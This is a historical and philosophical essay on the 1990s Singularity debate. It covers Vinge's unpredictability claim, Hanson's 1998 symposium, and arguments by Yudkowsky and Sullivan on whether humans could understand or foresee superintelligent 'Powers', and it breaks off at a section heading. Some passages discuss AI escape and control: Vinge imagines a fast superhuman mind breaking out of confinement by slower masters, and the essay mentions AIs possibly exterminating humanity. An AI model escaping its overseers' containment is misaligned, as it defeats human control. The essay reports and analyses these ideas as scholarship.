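# Would a superintelligent "Power" be predictable or benevolent? The early Singularity writers' disagreement

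## What is a Power, and who argued about it?

A Power is an intelligence vastly beyond the human. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, used the name for the godlike minds in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). Over the following years, a small circle of futurists, programmers and philosophers borrowed it for something they expected people to build, quite possibly within their lifetimes. They disagreed about what such a mind would do. Vinge held that humans could not foresee it. Others thought they could predict at least how it would treat humans, though some expected kindness and others hostility or indifference. Several of them later changed their minds.

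Nobody in this argument could examine a Power or anything close to one, so the participants reasoned from evolution, economics, physics and general ideas about what a mind is. They did much of this in novels, short essays and posts to a single mailing list.

Superintelligence is a drier word for much the same thing, though a Power is an extreme case. Bostrom (1997), then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The definition doesn't depend on what the intellect is made of, so a digital computer, a network of computers or a culture of brain tissue could all qualify.

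### Good's machine and Vinge's Singularity

The idea of a Power existed before the name. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Vinge (1993) quotes his argument in *Technological Singularity*: designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

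Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because the builders must learn from the machine how to control it, so they need its cooperation before they have any means of securing it. Good's steps do not supply that cooperation, because they concern only what the machine can do, not what it wants. Vinge thought that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but stopped short of its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

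Vinge called the event the "singularity." He used the word in a short column for *Omni* in 1983, gave talks on the idea through the decade, and explained it at length in a 1993 essay for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In that essay, the Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people must discard their old models of how the world works. He listed four ways it could happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might join themselves to computers so closely that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

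According to his colleague Stan Ulam, John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress that kept getting faster. Vinge used the word more narrowly. For him superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would be only a glut of technical riches. He explained in 1998 that he liked the term because mathematics and general relativity use it for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over. He did not mean that anything would become infinite.

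Two more of Vinge's distinctions run through the whole debate. The first is between weak superhumanity, meaning a mind of human quality that runs much faster, and strong superhumanity, meaning a mind that is better in kind as well as faster. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He believed that many speculations about superintelligence assumed the weak sort, but that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong sort. The second distinction is between a hard takeoff, in which machines go from human-level to far superhuman intelligence in hours to months, and a soft takeoff, in which this takes years or decades. Vinge expected a hard takeoff but hoped for a soft one, which he considered much safer.

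### The Powers of the novel

In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the galaxy is divided into Zones that limit how intelligent a mind can become. Near the galactic core, nothing can think at all. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where automation never gets past a modest level. Farther out is the Beyond, crowded with interstellar civilisations, and past that is the Transcend, where the Powers live. The Zones leave room in the story for characters of human-level intelligence, who would have little to do in a galaxy where superhuman minds could arise anywhere. Vinge described the Zones as a playing field for trying out different possibilities.

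The Powers differ a great deal in how they treat lesser beings. Old One does business with the peoples of the Beyond and, as it dies, leaves a human character with knowledge that helps to save them. The Blight, which kills Old One, enslaves or destroys whole civilisations after human researchers accidentally wake it in an ancient archive. The inhabitants of the Beyond call the study of Powers "applied theology". The name is a joke, but a field of study needs regularities, and Powers are partly knowable even in the book that supplied the word. The characters have some idea of how Powers usually behave, though the Blight still surprises them. None of this is evidence about real minds, but it shows that Vinge allowed more room for forecasting in his fiction than some of his admirers later would.

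The word passed from the novel, a space opera, to the Extropians mailing list, where subscribers used it in forecasts about the real future. The list belonged to the circle around the Extropy Institute, which the philosopher Max More had co-founded to promote transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to carry human life beyond its present form. One subscriber was Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, who wrote in 1998 that reading *True Names*, an earlier story of Vinge's, had shown him how he would spend the rest of his life. He became the list's strongest advocate of the Singularity, and at this stage he expected it to be a good thing. Another subscriber, Damien Sullivan, recalled that Yudkowsky believed Powers could work out why there is something instead of nothing. Sullivan had written a rejoinder objecting to the flat statement that the Powers are beyond human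 comprehension.

### The 1998 symposium

By then the Singularity had a large following, but the economist Robin Hanson thought it had received very little scrutiny. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations about it rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. To focus the discussion on one version of the concept, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, limited each commentator to 1,500 words. Thirteen people accepted, and Vinge replied to them individually. From 6 to 20 September 1998, Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who wanted to join debated the concept on the Extropians list.

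Good, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler and Freeman Dyson were among the 34 but sent no comment. The thirteen who commented were the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Hanson himself, and six others from the futurist world: Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Sullivan and Yudkowsky.

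This was a friendly sample, as Vinge noticed. He reported that people in his earlier conversations had most often doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to the human one. Hanson's commentators largely granted that this was possible and instead attacked Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable. The symposium is therefore a weak test of whether Powers are possible, but a rather good test of whether they would be unpredictable.

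Under pressure, Vinge reduced his position to two statements: that superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In a post of 7 September 1998, Hanson found little to object to in that wording. He was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge for some reason still liked the word. Hanson also wanted a defence of Vinge's views on timing, but did not get one. Yudkowsky replied on 11 September, offering to supply a coherent analysis on Vinge's behalf because Vinge was busy, but Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. On 16 September Hanson gave up and told the list that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with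 superhumans. That is a little unfair, because Vinge also said these changes would be harder to understand than past advances, though this is a much weaker claim than an impenetrable barrier.

More and Vita-More reprinted eight of the thirteen commentaries in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). They left out Benford, McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan and Yudkowsky, so readers who know the symposium only from the book miss the two men who had argued about Powers by that name.

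### What the word "singularity" covered

Part of the trouble was verbal. Bostrom's commentary, in the text that More and Vita-More print, points out that different authors, and sometimes one author on different occasions, had used "the singularity" for at least three things:

- Verticality: a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
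- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what we can deduce directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, people should say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other. He also thought it unfortunate that some writers had made Unpredictability part of the definition, because it created "a mental block". If "singularity" means an event that nobody can see past, then anyone who tries to predict what follows it seems to have misunderstood the word.

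Sandberg had made a different division, into three versions of the Singularity, which Broderick reported in his own commentary. In the Transcension, people become something more than human, completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is when the long S-shaped curve of progress begins to level off, which is nearly the reverse of Verticality. The Prediction Horizon, or Wall, is the date after which things become too weird for us to predict or understand much of what goes on. Broderick added that the Wall resembles the Transcension only as a side effect of our ignorance. If forecasters in 1998 could not see past some date, that reflects the limits of their knowledge and leaves open whether anything miraculous happens afterward. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three versions because it ended so many discussions, much as an appeal to the will of God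 does.

Other commentators tried to replace the word. Broderick preferred "the Spike", McCluskey suggested "the transcendence", Chislenko spoke of a "Concept Horizon", and More predicted a Surge instead of a Singularity. None of these caught on, but later philosophers mostly took Bostrom's advice. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses the word for a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. This is Good's explosion without any claim about prediction. Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, describes a discontinuity in history after which the human future depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. The claim that humans cannot usefully foresee what a superintelligence would do, or what the world would be like after it, is now treated separately. It is called the unpredictability claim or, on LessWrong, the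 *event horizon thesis*.

### Four things one might know about a mind

Even within that claim, "unpredictable" can mean several things. A man who hires a tax lawyer can't predict her actions, because he doesn't know which provisions she will rely on, but he can predict the result, a smaller bill. He might not understand her reasoning even if she explained it. He expects the smaller bill because he thinks he knows what she is trying to achieve, which in this debate is called her values. If she secretly worked for the tax office, she would be just as skilled, but she would use that skill to make his bill larger.

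The early Singularity writers constantly switched between these four. Vinge's milder statement, that progress would become less understandable, concerns thoughts and methods, while "unknowable" covers all four. Yudkowsky later used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the situation of the lawyer's client, who cannot predict a smarter agent's actions but is still fairly sure of their result. However, knowing an agent's values is not always enough to predict the result. In his commentary, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that wants to maximize total pleasure, and observed that it might be hard to compute what a universe containing the most pleasure would look like.

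Predictions that a Power will be kind or cruel are claims about its values. A benevolent Power aims at human good, a hostile one aims at human harm, and an indifferent one gives human good no weight. A writer can consistently believe that a Power's thoughts are incomprehensible and its intentions kind, but he needs a reason to expect kindness that does not depend on understanding those thoughts. Several people thought moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants, provided such a reason, since a sufficiently clever mind might discover those truths and act on them. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, weighs against this argument.

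The three labels describe a Power's aims, which are a poor guide to how many people would survive. A benevolent Power could make a terrible mistake. An indifferent one might kill people without malice because it needed matter and energy for its own projects. Agents with very different final goals may well want the same means to them, a claim called instrumental convergence. In his contribution to the symposium, Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether Singularities "upgrade mortal races, or disassemble us for spare atoms".

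## Why did Vinge think a superhuman mind would be unpredictable?

Vinge came to the unpredictability claim through his fiction, years before he had a name for it, and he never presented it as a single chain of reasoning. By 1993 he had four separate arguments and a metaphor, which support conclusions of different strengths. Some show at most that people do not know what a superintelligence would do, which a better theory might fix. Others, if sound, show that people cannot know this however hard they study. The rest show only that people cannot picture it, which is less of a handicap than it sounds, since mathematicians know that a four-dimensional cube has sixteen corners even though nobody can picture one.

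### The story he could not write

Vinge wrote the story "Bookworm, Run!" as a high-school senior in 1962, and it was published four years later, according to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). Its hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee to whom experimenters have given human intelligence through surgery and a radio link to an enormous database. The story is an early treatment of intelligence amplification, the use of machines to extend an existing mind. Vinge could write Norman because these enhancements make the chimpanzee about as intelligent as a clever human.

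Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. In his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he recalled that he had once tried to write something similar. John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began by telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. Vinge concluded that the problem extended beyond fiction, and that once greater intelligences exist, history reaches "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Yudkowsky (1998) says in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that this sentence won him over.

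The argument about fiction is that an author can't write a character who is cleverer than anyone alive, because he would have to come up with plans, jokes and decisions that nobody alive could think of.

Vinge needed another premise to extend his argument from novels to forecasts. He stated it most plainly in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, where he said that after the Singularity "the creative impetus would not be from us", so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". Anyone who extrapolates the history of technology is guessing what inventors will think of next. Human inventors are the forecaster's equals, but once inventors are superhuman, he has the same problem as a novelist trying to write a superhuman character.

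Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, like himself, had noticed the problem first. They try to write specific stories about what technology may do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to put the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future. Even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to the unknowable. In his 1983 *Omni* column, Vinge had already remarked that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

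His novels use several such devices. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers who have skipped the twenty-third century in suspended time find an Earth without people, and they never learn whether humankind left, turned into something else or died. The Zones of *A Fire Upon the Deep* are another. Vinge told Salon (1999) that *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place in a universe where computers can't become more powerful than a certain level. In notes he added to his essay in 2003, he wrote of the writers' "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or keeping them at a safe distance from the plot.

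Even if all its premises are true, the novelist's argument shows only that nobody can imagine such a mind from the inside or work out what it would say next. Vinge wanted it to show more. A forecast needs less detail than a novel and can be as coarse as "it will use a great deal of energy". Some of the difficulty also lies with the readers. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge said it was hard to write realistically about such futures because "the present-day audience and I are not post-human". A future could be fairly easy to forecast in outline and still not make a story that a human would want to read. The novelists' difficulty is therefore weak evidence that other people can't forecast such a future.

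### Humans as the animals

In his 1993 essay, Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for events a month or two after the Singularity, and the best he could find was the evolutionary rise of humankind. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each new design has to be tried out in the world itself. Humans can run trials in a mental model of the world, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

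He later extended the analogy to what one mind can explain to another. In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, an interview from about 2011, he imagined bringing Mark Twain to the twenty-first century in a time machine. Twain would understand it within a day or two, but nobody could explain it meaningfully to a goldfish. Earlier inventions had consequences that people hadn't expected but could understand afterwards, as Twain could. Vinge thought minds smarter than ours would leave us in the goldfish's position. He also told Reason that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

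If humans stand to a superintelligence as goldfish stand to humans, then people cannot know what it is doing, however much they study it. This makes the analogy Vinge's most ambitious argument. It assumes, first, that some gaps between minds are too wide for any explanation to cross, and the goldfish is a convincing example. It also assumes that the gap between humans and their successors would be of that kind, but the comparison with animals is no evidence for this. Perhaps humans have already crossed a threshold that goldfish never reach, beyond which minds can explain things to each other, if slowly.

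The mechanism Vinge described in 1993 doesn't close this gap either. The step from animals to humans added the ability to try things out in thought. In that passage, he described the step from humans to machines as running the same kind of trial faster. That is a good reason to expect rapid and violent change, but a poor reason to expect that we couldn't follow an explanation of it.

### The dog's thousand years

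Vinge knew that speed alone was not enough, so he separated weak from strong superhumanity. He introduced weak superhumanity while arguing against Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and use only their results. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their houses by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoners would have a year of thought for every half-minute of their masters', and over the years they would find a way out.

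Such a prisoner is dangerous, but its masters could understand the escape plan if someone wrote it down, only too late to stop it. A novelist could also write this character, by spending a month on a remark that the character makes in a second. Weak superhumanity therefore shows only that people couldn't work out the mind's plans in time. Vinge didn't expect such a mind to last long anyway. He thought that a merely fast mind would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is tens of thousands of years of its own. Elsewhere in the essay he reckoned that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after only a few thousand years.

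Vinge's thought experiment about a dog's mind running at very high speed was meant to show that speed alone doesn't give a mind new kinds of understanding. A dog can't understand a mortgage because of the way its mind works, and more time would not help. Human minds also work in a particular way, so there may be things that no human could grasp in any amount of time but that a mind of a different design could. This undermines the easiest reply to the goldfish analogy, which is that humans are clever enough to work out anything eventually.

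If the argument is sound, humans may never be able to know some things about a superintelligence. The dog is an example of a mind with limits that more time would not remove. The human mind may not have such limits. Even if it does, people might be able to predict a superintelligence's actions without understanding its thoughts, as a dog can learn what happens at the vet without knowing what a vet is for. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but the difference seemed profound to him.

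In the NASA symposium version of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) conceded that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed, "we might see something different". This aside, which he cut from the magazine version, implies that a mind's limits depend on its wiring, which can change. It had changed for Norman the chimpanzee, and by the same reasoning it could change for a human who became more intelligent along with the machines.

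A friend who worked in robotics had long before told Vinge that he accepted all his claims except the one about unintelligibility. The friend argued that the future would be intelligible to someone riding the curve of increasing intelligence, and he intended to ride it. Vinge told Lightspeed that this was fair. The world after the Singularity would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me", but people who had amplified their own intelligence could understand it. His claim about unintelligibility therefore applies only to humans who stay as they are.

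### Minds that merge and divide

Even so, Vinge expected that people who increased their own intelligence would have trouble recognising themselves. When people predict each other, they usually treat each person as a lasting self with its own interests. A bank lends a woman money because the person who signs the contract is the one who will lose her house if she doesn't pay.

Vinge thought that strongly superhuman minds would probably break this assumption. They would communicate at varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Pieces of a self could be copied or merged with others, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He called these essential features of strong superhumanity, and thought they would make the new era strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly it is brought to be". In his 2003 notes he wondered whether intelligence needs self-awareness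 only within a limited range of sizes. The most alien case he described was a "Digital Gaia", in which all the networked microprocessors embedded in the world's objects wake up together, in effect making reality itself aware. It is hard to say whose behavior one would be predicting in that case.

Vinge reached a similar conclusion by thinking about immortality. An immortal mind has to keep growing, or it ends up repeating itself like the tape loop. In an interview with Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, he compared the self to a thimbleful of indigo dye. The dye turns a bathtub quite blue, and some blue remains when the bathtub is poured into a swimming pool, but by the end of time the dye has gone into the Atlantic. A person who had grown a million or a billion times bigger would resemble his old self about as much as an adult resembles the zygote he grew from. Vinge was sure that he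 understood his own zygote as well as it had ever understood itself, and that it didn't understand him very well. So a person who hopes to become a Power can't work out what it would want from what he wants now.

This argument is a good reason to think that people cannot picture such minds, since the minds they readily picture all belong to separate persons, but it is a weaker reason to think that people cannot predict them. Companies merge, split up and open branches, and an economist can still say something useful about their prices.

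Vinge's premises are also forecasts. He predicted that superhuman minds would share thoughts at high bandwidth and consist of many competent parts. He also hoped to get "best guesses" from thinking about strong superhumanity, so he must have believed that some things could be foreseen.

### Where a model fails

Vinge added a metaphor to these arguments with the word "singularity". He first used it in this sense in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference with Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan. In his 1983 *Omni* column, he called the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

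The singularity metaphor mixes two ideas. One comes from mathematics, where, as the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction explains, an equation stops giving meaningful results at some point. Physicists who meet such an equation look for a better theory of the same region. On that reading, people do not know what follows the arrival of superhuman minds because they are using the wrong model, and they might learn more with a better one. The other idea is the black hole, from which no message can reach anyone outside, however good their theory is. This would mean that people cannot know what follows superhuman minds, even with a better model.

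Vinge never chose between claiming that new models must be applied and claiming that the world would pass beyond our understanding. He made both claims in the same sentence of the 1987 passage. It is hard to see who could apply new models to a world beyond our understanding.

Neither image gives a reason to believe anything about minds. The metaphor describes the conclusion of the other arguments, if they work. It also implies less unpredictability than most readers have noticed. Vinge told Lightspeed that a few types of information do come out of a black hole in general relativity, and that he had this in mind when he borrowed the term. An outside observer can measure the hole's mass, spin and electric charge. By analogy, people might be able to learn a few coarse facts about a superintelligence, even if they could learn nothing else about it.

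### Neither kind nor cruel

Vinge couldn't infer from these arguments how the new minds would treat people, and he didn't claim to. Being unable to foresee a choice is no reason to expect a good one or a bad one. He listed both good and bad possibilities, including human extinction. He also thought people could influence the outcome because they would set the initial conditions, though it might not be clear which way to push, as with starting an avalanche.

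In the NASA version, Vinge imagined a possible best case in which a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. People would live in a universe that they "never really understood, but filled with benevolent gods". He considered this a dream. He thought that rules strict enough to make such a servant safe would also make it clearly less able than machines without them, and that competition would favour those machines. Still, he evidently saw no contradiction in a being that is good to humans but that they cannot understand.

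Vinge then questioned whether "good" was the right word. From one angle the new era looked to him like many of our happiest dreams, and from another it looked a lot like the worst case. He concluded that it was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes "isolated, immutable minds" joined by narrow channels such as speech. Once minds share most of their thoughts, it becomes unclear who is doing what to whom. If two minds pool their memories and one later leaves with all of them, it may be impossible to say whether it stole them. He did expect some kind of ethics to survive. He suggested that there might be rules for telling self from other by the bandwidth of the connection, and he saw a hint of the new ethics in a maxim he remembered as Good's, to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you.

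Vinge suspected that the question of whether a Power would be kind would stop making sense, which is a stronger claim than that the answer is uncertain. He was probably right only about life among the Powers. Humans who declined to join them would still be separate minds who talk slowly, and a Power could feed, ignore or kill them in the ordinary sense of those words. Vinge's own hope for people who remained unaltered was "benign treatment", a phrase that still relies on ordinary ideas of good and evil.

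### After 1993

Two years after the essay, Vinge gave Kelly the strongest version of the claim. He said his vision was very narrow and came down to machines smarter than any human and the end of the human era, with things "completely unknowable beyond that point". He partly retreated at the 1998 symposium, but by 2003 he was again telling an interviewer, Blaschke, that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". He said his opinions had not changed substantially since 1981, and added that his mathematical background did not specially qualify him to reach such conclusions.

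In the same interviews, Vinge looked for support in Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. One explanation is that civilisations destroy themselves. Vinge had come to give more weight to another, that they become so weird that there is no way to interact with them, because he could see humankind "becoming weird" before his eyes. If he was right, astronomers see no sign of other civilisations because many have already passed through a Singularity. But astronomers would also see nothing if the galaxy were empty, so the observation does little to favour his explanation over its rivals.

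The claim also shaped what he could usefully forecast. He believed a Singularity would make the distant future unpredictable, so when he spoke in 2007 to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, he described futures in which the Singularity never happens.

Vinge still made some predictions about superhuman minds. According to the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen*, a summary of the talk, he repeated that the other side is unknowable, but then said he was not convinced by fears that AIs would exterminate humanity. He thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, since human minds can function without massive connectivity. He answered "About four hours" when someone asked how long AIs might be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain.

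The answer was surely half a joke, but it was also a real forecast. It rests on usefulness rather than kindness, unlike his more hopeful 1996 essay, and it requires some knowledge of what a superintelligence would find useful. Vinge was still calling the aftermath of the Singularity "fundamentally unintelligible" in the Lightspeed interview, around 2011.

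## Could a human understand a greater mind?

In his symposium commentary, Hanson doubted the assumption behind the goldfish analogy, that minds stand in a single ranking and no creature can understand anything about another far above it. He thought goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought. A goldfish presumably doesn't understand other goldfish either, so its failure to understand humans may have little to do with the size of the gap between them.

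### Hanson's threshold

Hanson thinks the important step in recent evolution came when human ancestors acquired general language, perhaps because living in large tribes forced them to keep track of who said what about whom. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, from far more restricted ones. Animals have impressive skills but little ability to abstract from their experiences or communicate them. He thinks a mind can understand the general nature of another mind if it can think abstractly at all and knows enough about minds. Humans can think abstractly, and they keep learning about minds from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animals.

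He allowed that people might need new concepts to understand the most capable new minds. But he saw little reason to think people couldn't develop those concepts or have someone explain them, and he pointed out how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in a few years. He also accepted that each person may be able to handle only so much complexity, but he denied that humanity as a whole has such a limit, because groups already understand things and run systems that no member could alone.

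This is a good answer to the analogy, because a goldfish illustrates the limits of a mind without general language, and humans have general language. But it doesn't show that humans could understand every greater mind. There may be a second threshold, and humans might have no idea what it is.

Hanson also used "understand" broadly. He wrote that some "really stupid computer intelligences" could understand almost anything explained to them in enough detail, and that CYC, a project to encode common sense as logical statements, needed much less detail. A program that stores a description of a wedding and draws a few conclusions from it understands weddings in a sense, but few people would be satisfied with understanding a superintelligence in that way.

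In July 1998 Hanson answered a gentler analogy on the Extropians list. James Ganong had compared people thinking about life after the Singularity to children trying to understand adults, and concluded that nobody could yet say anything meaningful about it. Hanson drew the opposite conclusion, because understanding the adult world is a child's full-time job and nearly all children succeed at it, and "when they do, we call them adults." But children grow adult brains while they learn, so their success is more encouraging for Vinge's friend, who meant to become more intelligent along with the machines, than for people whose brains stay as they are.

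### Perceptual Transcends

In a December 1996 post, Yudkowsky had already described what a second threshold might look like. When reading, for example, a child spells out c, a, t, while a practised reader sees the whole word at once. For the practised reader, the word has become what Yudkowsky called a semantic primitive, a unit of thought that needs no assembly. Minds combine primitives into larger semantic structures, such as arguments or plans. He held that a mind's smartness depends on which primitives it has, how they can combine and what it can do with the results.

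In what Yudkowsky called a "Perceptual Transcend", the structures of one generation of minds become the primitives of the next. Whatever the older minds could invent is obvious to the newer ones, and whatever the older minds could comprehend with effort is obvious in retrospect. A mind one such step beyond ours would take in all human knowledge "in a single flash of experience", as people now take in a picture. Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power. He left open whether such a mind would also have qualitatively new types of thought, but he thought it would be beyond us even without them. Human brains could not comprehend its primitives and could only simulate them "through billions of years of labor". He admitted that he had come up with the idea in about thirty seconds, and he expected the Powers to do better.

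Yudkowsky was answering a subscriber who posted as Twirlip, who had objected that the rise in ability from damaged minds to healthy ones doesn't show that ability keeps rising, since it might level off "at some universal point". Yudkowsky's answer improves on Vinge's analogies because it describes a mechanism, but that also makes the claim easier to attack. A reader who sees whole words can still spell them out for a child, so perhaps a Power could spell out its primitives for us.

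### One area of truth

Sullivan attacked it at this point, in the rejoinder to Yudkowsky that became his symposium commentary. He borrowed the term for a being that finds our most advanced theorems obvious because they are built into its brain, much as a simple sense of number may be built into ours. Dogs probably have a built-in sense of number too, he wrote, but they can't abstract beyond it, as humans did when they discovered transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections. He thought a Power that grasped these numbers by instinct would be "rather philosophically unprofound".

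Sullivan asked his readers to picture a square that contains all truths, and inside it a branching tree of the truths that can be reached from what is already known. Suppose the tree is everything humans have learned, and a newborn Power finds all of it obvious. The Power can grow several more layers of branches faster than we can, but it is still inside the square, and a broad-minded person with enough time and desire might well be able to follow it there.

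Sullivan's main reason was a result from the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine, now called a universal machine, that can imitate any other computing machine, given a description of that machine's rules and enough memory and time. Sullivan noted that many people seem able to act as universal machines, since they can follow rules one at a time and write down the results. If a Power is also a computing machine, a person with enough paper could carry out every step of its thinking. Minds would then differ in memory and speed, as computers do. Sullivan saw no evidence that anything differs from us in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch. His thesis was that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings "share the same area of comprehensibility".

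The argument fails if a Power can do something that no computing machine can, such as finish an infinite calculation. Vinge did not rely on that possibility. In his reply to Sullivan, he wrote that he didn't expect superhumans to compute effectively with infinite numbers or work out first causes, though such things no longer seemed starkly impossible to him. On this point he was closer to Sullivan than to Yudkowsky.

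Sullivan added a corollary: "'I' may never know if I'm wrong." If some truths are beyond human comprehension, humans can't confirm this by inspecting them. Nobody has seen such a truth, and the theory of computation gives him some further reason to think that none exist.

### Four hundred thousand lifetimes

Sullivan's claim holds only "given time and data", and a human lifetime limits the time. A person who carried out one step of a computation every second, without ever sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion steps in a life of eighty years.

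Suppose that a Power takes a thousand trillion (10<sup>15</sup>) steps a second. This is a modest assumption, since the largest supercomputers are already about a thousand times faster. To follow one second of the Power's thought, she would need 10<sup>15</sup> seconds, or about 32 million years, which is 400,000 lifetimes. Yudkowsky's "billions of years" was therefore no exaggeration, since a billion years of this work would cover about half a minute of the Power's thinking.

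Hanson's point about groups helps a little. If the work could be divided perfectly among all eight billion people on Earth, they would finish that one second of thought in about 35 hours. But many computations can't be divided this way, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Even when the work can be divided, each participant sees only a tiny part of it.

It isn't clear that anyone in this story has understood anything. A shorter job would be to check by hand the billion chess positions behind a single move by Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At one position a second, this would take a clerk 32 years. She could vouch for every step, but if asked why the move is good, she could only answer that it got the highest score. A grandmaster might say that the move gives up a pawn to trap a rook, and could explain what would change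 if the rook stood one square to the left. Only the grandmaster understands the move in the ordinary sense, although the clerk would have done far more work.

Turing's result guarantees that a human with enough time and paper could carry out every step of a Power's thinking. Understanding that thinking requires an explanation short enough to keep in mind, and Turing's result doesn't guarantee that one exists. Some long computations do have short explanations. A person can understand why compound interest grows without adding up a bank's ledgers by hand. For other computations, the shortest explanation may be nearly as long as the computation itself. Whether humans could understand a Power therefore depends on how far its thinking can be compressed without losing the reasons for it, rather than on the number of steps. Neither Sullivan nor Yudkowsky had any evidence about how far it could be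 compressed.

One of Yudkowsky's own comparisons gives some hope. He wrote that the difference between what a mind can invent and what it can comprehend is somewhat like the difference between P and NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving one. Many of a Power's inventions might likewise be easier to understand than to find, so people could see why they work even if they could never have found them.

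After the symposium, Yudkowsky (1998) gave another reason in *Singularity Analysis* to doubt that large numbers of people would help. He argued that extra computing power gives a mind a finer "perceptual granularity", so it can break concepts into smaller parts and think with those. In his example, six billion humans who know a trillion words between them would have little advantage over a machine that has heard only a hundred words but has formed the concept of a letter. The example illustrates well how a mind with little experience might surpass minds with a lot, but it is a poor argument that humans couldn't understand such a mind, because a five-year-old can learn the concept of a letter once somebody has formed it.

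He also imagined a machine with a "codic cortex" that perceives computer code directly, as the visual cortex lets people perceive shapes. Human programmers, he wrote, are like people who try to learn geometry without a visual cortex. But people blind from birth can learn geometry and prove the same theorems as sighted people, though they may need longer and may never know what it is like to see a triangle. The comparison suggests that humans could know a good deal about such a machine's work without knowing what it is like to do it.

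The stronger objection is still that understanding might come too late. In July 1998 one subscriber to the list called superintelligences "bigger and faster, but understandable", even in detail, but added that the detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it came. The subscriber compared this to an old processor trying to decrypt keys that a much newer one generates and changes every day. A human who finally worked out a Power's thoughts would know only what it had been thinking in the past. Even this late understanding would be enough to refute the claim that such minds are intrinsically unknowable, but it would be of little use to anyone deciding what to do about one.

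### What insects know about people

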